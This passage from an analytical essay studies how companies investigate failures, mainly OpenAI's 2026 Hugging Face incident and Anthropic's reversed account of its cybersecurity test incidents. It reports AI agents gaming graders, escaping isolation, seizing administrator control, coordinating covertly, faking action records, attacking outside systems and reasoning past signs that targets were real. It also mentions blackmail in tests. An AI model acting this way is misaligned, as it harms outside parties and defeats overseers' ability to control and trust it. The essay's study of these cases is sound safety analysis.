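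Lawyers for crash victims disputed this. In October 2013 a Los Angeles jury cleared Toyota over a fatal crash, but later that month an Oklahoma jury held the company responsible for a 2007 crash that had killed one woman and injured another. Toyota settled before the Oklahoma jury could decide on punitive damages. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the source code for the victims, had testified in that case that a small memory error could stop the program that controlled the throttle. He had shown how the software could fail, but nobody could demonstrate that it had failed that way in the car that crashed, because such a failure might leave no trace.

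In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals. It had assured customers that it had dealt with the cause when it knew that more of its cars were at risk.

The Toyota case therefore fails the fourth condition, or at best leaves it in dispute, because the most thorough outside inquiry did not blame the electronics. An observer in 2010 could have seen almost every sign of a distorted investigation: an expensive new technology, a company that denied fault, and worried customers. Toyota was also dishonest, but about floor mats and pedals, and no executive had staked the company's future on those. Fear of lawsuits and lost sales is enough to explain the dishonesty.

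### Hiding a cause and failing to see one

Concealment is simpler than distortion because people know about a cause and withhold it. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because both produce the same reassuring statement. We can tell them apart by comparing what a company said with what its own staff had already concluded.

| Episode | What staff had concluded | What the company told outsiders | Best description |
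|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's crack, 2019 | The hull was beyond repair | The support ship had withdrawn | Concealment |
| Titan's bang, 2022 | Rush thought the hull had moved in its frame | The same | Distortion, probably sincere |
| Ismay's report, 2010 | Managers had asked only for reasons to trust Horizon | Horizon was reliable | Distortion through the instructions |
| 737 MAX, late 2018 | MCAS needed a redesign | Pilots already had a procedure | Partial disclosure |
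| Toyota's mats and pedals | More cars were at risk | The company had dealt with the cause | Concealment, without a technical bet |

In 2019, Rush knew about the crack and let customers believe that a ship was the only problem. Three years later, he seems to have deceived himself before he deceived anyone else. An outside investigator with access to OceanGate's emails could have found the crack in an afternoon, but would have needed a plot of the strain readings against depth to learn what the bang meant.

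Distortion can also turn into concealment. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had known about bugs in Horizon and not disclosed them. Managers could no longer say that nobody had told them. But by then the Post Office had been prosecuting people on Horizon's figures for more than a decade, and each conviction had made it harder to admit the figures might be wrong. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

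## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the dispute over its cause

OpenAI published evidence implicating its own training within six weeks of discovering that its models had attacked another company, whereas the Post Office defended Horizon for more than a decade. Some critics still think OpenAI didn't go far enough, because they believe the real cause was large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Others object that OpenAI's terms for outside researchers studying the incident excluded the training altogether.

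### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the most the models could do.

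Many of the agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI service and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

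Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, after a security alert, OpenAI found agents that had taken control of part of its own research systems. It connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day.

The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks days earlier, and OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted those answers. But in their written reasoning they expected a stricter scorer that would check how they had found each answer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it.

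### What OpenAI blamed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and drew lessons mostly about security, such as containment, monitoring and access controls. It also said the incident pointed to a need for better alignment, but it did not discuss how it had trained the models. OpenAI had known about its part in the attack for only a day and called its findings preliminary, so little can be inferred from the omission.

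In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI went much further, attributing the misbehaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It listed three: the test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals.

Strong evidence links the agents' message board to impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up there (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Persistence also mattered, since agents were more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. It let some of them reason for far longer than its products can.

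OpenAI discussed reward hacking first in its lessons for alignment, but it is not among the three events. Staff who reviewed the models' training records found that cheating "rose over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident". In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy.

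During training, agents also became more likely to probe the computer systems around their tasks and to share data with one another through unofficial channels. OpenAI thinks the sharing began as a side effect of training its models to collaborate through an official tool.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, has a slightly different list, with four patterns of misbehaviour starting with reward hacking. But OpenAI was more tentative there about the effect of training, writing that the rewards for probing and complex cheating "may have contributed" to what the research model did in July.

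### How rare the conditions were

None of the three events in the technical report looks very rare. For 22% of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution, so if OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have received one of these. OpenAI wants its models to be persistent and described persistence as crucial for complex work. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May.

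The events were also connected, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep going, and an agent that keeps going is more likely to come across other agents. Suppose that an impossible task, long persistence and contact with other agents each had a 10% chance of occurring. If they were unrelated, all three would coincide once in 1,000 attempts. If the impossible task raised the chance of persistence to 50%, and persistence raised the chance of contact to 50%, all three would coincide once in 40 attempts (10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%).

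OpenAI can defend the word "outlier" if it was comparing the test with ordinary use of its products. In its later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym fell by up to a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. In July, OpenAI also wrote that it had so far found no other model activity on a similar scale. The incident may well have been an outlier in severity, but the conditions behind it seem fairly normal for the training and testing that OpenAI also has to do.

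Other incidents make the description harder to accept. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping from isolation to cheat on tasks, and METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. In September, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier episode involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki. OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the episode.

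### What staff had already seen

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

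On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the internal service they were using for messages. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the outage had not known about the first board or how much the agents' messages mattered.

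OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in its blog post that they "should have". Only "should have" is an admission of fault. Someone may have softened the report for legal reasons, since outside lawyers were helping with the response. But OpenAI used the franker wording in the document that more people were likely to read, so the difference is poor evidence of a cover-up.

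The missed warnings resemble the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test run in June. They may have been reluctant to delay research their leaders cared about, or assumed that isolated agents could do little harm. On 26 August, the company was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings.

### The two-week pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. We would expect leaders determined to protect reinforcement learning to resist such a pause. But OpenAI gave as its reasons both the incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. We therefore cannot tell whether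 the incident alone would have led to a pause.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also expanded its automated monitoring of agents, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

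OpenAI is also changing its training by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. It plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run if misbehaviour gets worse. These are repairs to reinforcement learning, which suggests that OpenAI's staff can name it as part of the problem. But the repairs would all leave the method in use, much as SpaceX changed how it loaded helium but kept its very cold oxygen.

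### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. They eventually spent six days there because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

Those terms gave OpenAI most of the powers that determine how independent an investigation is.

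| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Pay | OpenAI paid them nothing, but gave them free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
| Access | OpenAI supplied the data and expanded it on request |
| Published text | The investigators wrote it, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms |

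Six of the seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and how they worked together. Wijk and colleagues added the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident, at OpenAI's request. They concluded that it had, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen during training, or whether the incident was an outlier or part of a wider pattern. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process and its planned remedies. How an agent's motives arise from training is a central question in METR's own proposal for such investigations, according to The Decoder.

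The scope of the outside investigation kept Wijk and colleagues from pursuing at least one promising lead, though they did report it. A researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. OpenAI's own staff did investigate the training and blamed it for some of the communication between agents.

OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property in both cases. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 such quotations. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

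### The next invitation

The auditors in Gujarat depended for future work on the plants they inspected. METR did not need OpenAI's money, but it needed AI companies to keep giving its researchers access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their study might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they "stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

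This is more candid than anything from the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment, who thought other people were the biased ones, but readers cannot tell from it which passages changed. Still, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of its agents joining an attack they recognised was out of scope, and some agents faking parts of the records of their own actions.

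Lack of time probably harmed the investigation more than politeness did. Until their third visit, the investigators thought the name of one of the main coordinating agents referred to a project phase. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could read only a small part themselves. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

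### Was the inquiry too restricted?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms had made an independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash with the wreckage destroyed and only days to read a mass of documents.

Wildeford is right about the time, but his comparison is too harsh about the evidence from the week of the attack. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July, partly because OpenAI kept supplying more. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 from a broader search, including some they already had. A company trying to hide what its agents did that week would probably have stopped supplying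 records after the first visit.

The comparison fits the excluded periods better. The official dates began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the training in May and June, and of the week after 13 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. Platformer calls the company's discussion of what followed minimal. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its graphs of rising misbehaviour either, but the graphs make the company look bad, so it had little reason to exaggerate them.

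OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders, and Wijk and colleagues think the study sets an excellent precedent. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. They therefore did not confirm the company's explanation of the cause, though a reader who hears only that it commissioned an independent investigation could easily assume they had.

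### Reinforcement learning as a cause

The other criticism is that OpenAI repaired a list of symptoms and left the method that produced them alone. OpenAI could reply that it did blame its training, in public and with examples. To judge between them, it helps to set out the possible causes in the order an investigator would reach them:

1. Agents could leave each other messages and reach the internet through a service that OpenAI had not isolated well enough.
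2. The test contained tasks that no agent could solve in the intended way.
3. In training, graders had sometimes rewarded cheating, which made it more common.
4. Reinforcement learning on a very large scale will always include some faulty tasks and graders, and more capable models will find more of them.

OpenAI clearly identified the third cause and came close to identifying the fourth. It wrote that some reward hacks still slip through as its tasks become more complex and its models more capable. It also wrote that the size of its training runs, combined with faults in its task setup, makes it hard to ensure that a model can solve every problem in the intended way. But it did not conclude that more incidents are likely as long as it trains models like this. David Robinson drew a similar conclusion, arguing that the way OpenAI releases models guarantees periodic failures.

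"Reinforcement learning" is too broad to be a very useful explanation. Without it, the models would probably not have been capable or persistent enough to attack Hugging Face, but they also couldn't have attacked it without the computers they ran on. An engineer who learns that reinforcement learning caused the incident still doesn't know which grader to fix. The third cause is much more useful because staff can find tasks that reward cheating and repair or remove them.

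But leaders, as well as engineers, act on an investigation. They have to decide how large the next training run should be and how long to wait before starting it, and the fourth cause is directly relevant to both decisions. OpenAI's leaders seem to have accepted some of this reasoning when they postponed their largest run. The general cause is therefore specific enough to be useful, although leaders can't tell from it alone when it would be safe to resume.

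The published evidence cannot establish whether the fourth cause is true. OpenAI found that cheating rose during training, but the models were also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat even if no grader has rewarded it for cheating. Comparing companies does not help much, because the leading developers all use reinforcement learning and there is no comparison group without it.

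OpenAI could test the idea by training two smaller models in the same way, one on the original tasks and the other after staff had repaired every task known to reward cheating. Suppose the first model goes from probing its surroundings in 1% of attempts to 5% during training. If the second model stays at 1%, the faulty tasks explain the whole increase, and OpenAI's narrower diagnosis is enough. If it still rises to 4%, the known faults explain only a quarter of the increase. The rest could come from faults that staff missed or from something more basic about the method, and either would strengthen the critics' case.

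### Applying the five conditions

OpenAI's leaders had committed to reinforcement learning before July 2026, and the company's training records contained evidence against how it was using the method. The case therefore meets the first two conditions for a technical bet to distort an internal investigation.

It mostly fails the third, because OpenAI described how its training had rewarded cheating and announced changes to that training. The critics' best evidence is the sentence about an "outlier scenario", which omits reward hacking from the list of events and makes a predictable problem sound like bad luck. That sentence plays down the role of training, but the next two pages contain the evidence against it.

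The case also fails the fourth condition, since no inquiry outside OpenAI's control has named reinforcement learning as a cause. This is largely because OpenAI excluded training from the only outside study. The case would fail this condition even if the critics were right, so failing it does little to clear the company.

The fifth condition lacks direct evidence, since no published document or testimony shows that OpenAI excluded training from the study, or called the incident an outlier, to protect its bet. OpenAI had other reasons to keep outsiders away from its training methods: competitors would like to know them, its own investigation was unfinished, and the break-in at another company could lead to a lawsuit. A company with no doubts about reinforcement learning might therefore have offered the same terms.

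## Anthropic's reversal on the cause of its 2026 security incidents

OpenAI has kept to its explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two different explanations of its own security incidents less than six weeks apart, both based mostly on the same transcripts. On 30 July 2026 it mainly blamed how the tests were set up. On 9 September it withdrew that judgement and faulted the models as well.

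### The July account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. All three happened during hacking exercises built by a partner company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

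Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise.

The July account also contained much of the evidence against this view. It quoted Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, writing early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. The model then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's conduct fell short regardless of what it believed, and promised more training. The account also reported that an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised it was in a real company's systems and carried on.

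### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

In July, Anthropic inferred the models' beliefs from their chains of thought. In its September report, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It already knew the risk from its own earlier tests, which had shown that models do not always write down everything that influences them. For the new report, it also examined the Mythos 5 transcript in several other ways.

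Staff showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems, while the original had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had asked the original this question, and 27% of the time its reasoning didn't address it. But the rest of the time it described the results as part of the simulation, so it was misreading evidence that it could read correctly when shown it without context.

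The researchers also re-ran the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the systems were real. It then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. If a mistaken belief had been causing the behaviour, correcting the belief should have reduced it.

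A blunt statement that the model was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Reminders about the limits of the task worked less reliably. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue.

Finally, staff examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that translates it into sentences. The model described its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those steps the tool's output described them as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

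It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

That last finding makes the case hard to classify. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. A model that talks itself out of recognising what it could have known falls between the two. Anthropic now counts this as misalignment, so its reversal came partly from new evidence and partly from a stricter standard. That standard seems right for deciding what to fix, because a model that reasons this way may misjudge the next environment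 too, even if engineers secure the last one.

### The other two models

The effect of the stricter standard is clearest for Opus 4.7, since Anthropic had known the main facts in July.

| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company's systems and continued, assuming they were part of the exercise | Did the same, which was reckless because it did not check whether it had permission |
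| Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet but convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Reasoned with a bias towards continuing, and changed its behaviour little when the signs were stronger |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised its target was real | Stopped, but probably by luck |

The new experiments on Opus 4.7 were, if anything, slightly reassuring. When staff added a notice that outsiders had no permission to enter, the model engaged with the real system at all in about 23% of re-runs, down from about 69%.

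The research model's result was less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In September, staff replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an 82% chance of stopping within 300 actions (1 − 0.945³⁰). But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

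Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's output also described some part of its surroundings as fake, which was true in these exercises.

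### A fourth incident

The July search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but the agents overlooked a set in which models had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit that also took part in the study at OpenAI.

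Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic missed other serious incidents, though the search relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misbehaviour by the others.

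The fourth incident fits the July diagnosis better than the others. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. But it also entered outside systems without questioning whether it was allowed to, so better training might still have helped. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth than the first three.

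### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It did find milder examples during reinforcement learning, in which a model noticed a rule and then argued its way around it. An automated classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. Rewarded behaviour should become more common during training, so Anthropic concluded from the decline that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning.

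But the average rate can fall even if biased reasoning becomes more common on some tasks. Suppose 5% of tasks reward biased reasoning and the other 95% discourage it. If the rate starts at 3.4% in both groups, then rises to 21% in the first and falls to 1% in the second, the overall rate still falls to 2.0%. Anthropic partly answered this objection by separately measuring the excuse that a reckless act is acceptable because the surroundings are simulated, which is the closest to the excuse in the incident. Mythos 5 used it mostly in a group of tasks involving websites and computer programs, some of which had no proper solution. Across this group of tasks, the excuse's frequency fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% during training.

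Anthropic's most damaging admission is that it released Mythos 5 without training it on tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It had early versions of these tasks, and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version it released did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

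A later experiment supports this. Staff took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model ended at 4.1. But the two original versions also differed in that only the released one was trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might discourage a model from checking whether it has permission. The missing tasks also cannot explain all four incidents, since other models caused three of them.

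Nine days before the reversal, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named both alignment problems and presented flawed reinforcement learning tasks as a suspected contributor to them. By the spring, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. During a month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its tasks for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

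To see how much harm flawed tasks could do, staff trained a model on 80 of them. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the ordinary models, including Mythos 5, did so. Flawed tasks can therefore make a model dangerous, but the experiment does not show how much they contributed to Mythos 5's actual behaviour.

### Who could check these findings

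Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders cannot inspect the training records behind the company's conclusions about the cause. The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 4 August, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain this incident.

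*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of what AISI's researchers call motivated reasoning. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real, all supporting the conclusion that it was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the target was a real person. Mythos 5 continued in every run they observed, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm someone real. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

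This supports Anthropic's September diagnosis of the behaviour but not its account of the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours finishing tasks, but acknowledge that they lacked the training information needed to test this. They also question how much the newer models have improved. In their simulations, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had its own embarrassment to explain, so it was not disinterested either.

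METR is in a better position to investigate the cause. By 9 September it had signed an eight-week agreement that the two sides could extend. Anthropic promised it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators. But when Anthropic announced them, it did not mention access to training data or say who would control the published text.

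METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It published two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, which readers could mistake for the incident inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a company document and did not investigate the incidents. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If Anthropic can also redact the incident report, METR might tell readers whether it accepts the company's account of the training without being able to show them the evidence for that judgment.

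### Why the first diagnosis was wrong

Anthropic attributes its first diagnosis to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It published six days after finding them, which helps explain why it missed transcripts and did no re-runs. But it could have published just as quickly without saying what the models believed. UK AISI found its incident on 28 July and published a report a week later. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers said they were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. They published their study of the model's alignment in October.

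Simple error better explains the confident wording. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, several involving Claude, in which alarming behaviour by AI models turned out to have a benign explanation. Anthropic's staff had good reason to expect another benign explanation, especially since the models had been told something false. This accounts fairly well for Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real.

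Commitment to its alignment methods could also have influenced Anthropic, which relies on them to argue that its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic could protect that argument by blaming a badly configured test instead of the models, which would have meant admitting that testing before release had missed something serious.

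All three of Anthropic's errors in July favoured the company. It accepted the models' stated beliefs, read too much into the research model's decision to stop, and was lenient about Opus 4.7. If each judgement had been equally likely to err in either direction, all three would have favoured Anthropic one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of bias. Rivalry with OpenAI could also have produced this pattern. The July account listed how Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, and a company that wanted to look safer than its competitor would prefer an operational explanation whatever it thought of its training methods.

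The reversal is evidence against a strong commitment by Anthropic's leaders to their technical bet. The company published the evidence that contradicted its first account and admitted that it had chosen the less aligned version of Mythos 5. Its leaders may have expected METR to find these things anyway, but in that case the prospect of outside scrutiny would still have helped bring them to light. The first account seems most likely to have been a hurried mistake, perhaps with some wishful thinking.

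### The five conditions

The July account at least roughly meets the first three conditions for distortion by a technical bet. Anthropic had committed itself to its training methods, its staff had transcripts that pointed to a problem with the models, and they treated that problem as secondary. But they had corrected this by September, so the distortion, if it was one, lasted less than six weeks.

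Even then, Anthropic wrote that current training approaches could probably fix these particular problems, and its main remedies were more alignment training and better reinforcement learning tasks. It did not claim that these approaches would be enough for much more powerful models, and called that an unsolved problem.

The fourth condition has not been met, because Anthropic corrected itself before any outside inquiry into these incidents had reported. AISI investigated a different incident and could not examine the training. The condition could still be met if METR names the training methods as a cause.

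There is no direct evidence for the fifth condition. Nobody has published a draft or testimony showing that staff called the incidents operational to protect the company's methods. Anthropic has said that its employees may speak to METR about confidential matters, so METR could ask them who wrote the sentence comparing the two kinds of failure, and whether anyone who had read the Opus 4.7 transcripts objected to it.

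## What AI companies have blamed for bad behaviour and disappointing models

AI companies publicly explained their models' misbehaviour well before the security incidents of July 2026. Five of these explanations came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. A company can trace such a failure to its operations (how staff set up or released a model), to the data the model learned from, or to reward signals (the scores it received during reinforcement learning). It can also blame its overall approach of scaling and reinforcement learning.

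| Failure | Cause the company named | Where that cause lies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users, April 2025 | New training signals, including users' ratings, weakened the main one | Reward signals, plus the decision to launch | None named |
| Grok kept raising "white genocide", May 2025 | An employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions | Operations | None named, but xAI published the instructions |
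| Grok praised Hitler, July 2025 | A software update that brought back outdated instructions | Operations | None named, but xAI published the new instructions |
| ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, explained April 2026 | A reward for a "nerdy" style favoured such words | Reward signals | None named |
| Claude attempted blackmail in tests, explained May 2026 | Gaps in safety training let habits from internet text show through | Data and alignment training | None on Claude, but other researchers tested a similar idea on small models |

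### Rewards for flattery and for goblins

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

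On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

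Suppose a candid answer scores 10 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 15 points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the candid answer wins by 5 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15). If each counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The model then treats users the way Prendergast's yes-men treat their boss.

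OpenAI also blamed its own decision to launch. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI called releasing it "the wrong call" and admitted that none of its tests before launch specifically tracked flattery. Willison compared this second account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The account's main weakness is that it offers only an "early assessment" of the cause and describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal.

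A year later, the company investigated a less serious problem more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later found that answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its uses of the word. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in those answers as in others.

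Staff then compared training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. Mentions of goblins also rose at nearly the same relative rate in training answers produced without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy style, partly because the company reused models' answers as training examples.

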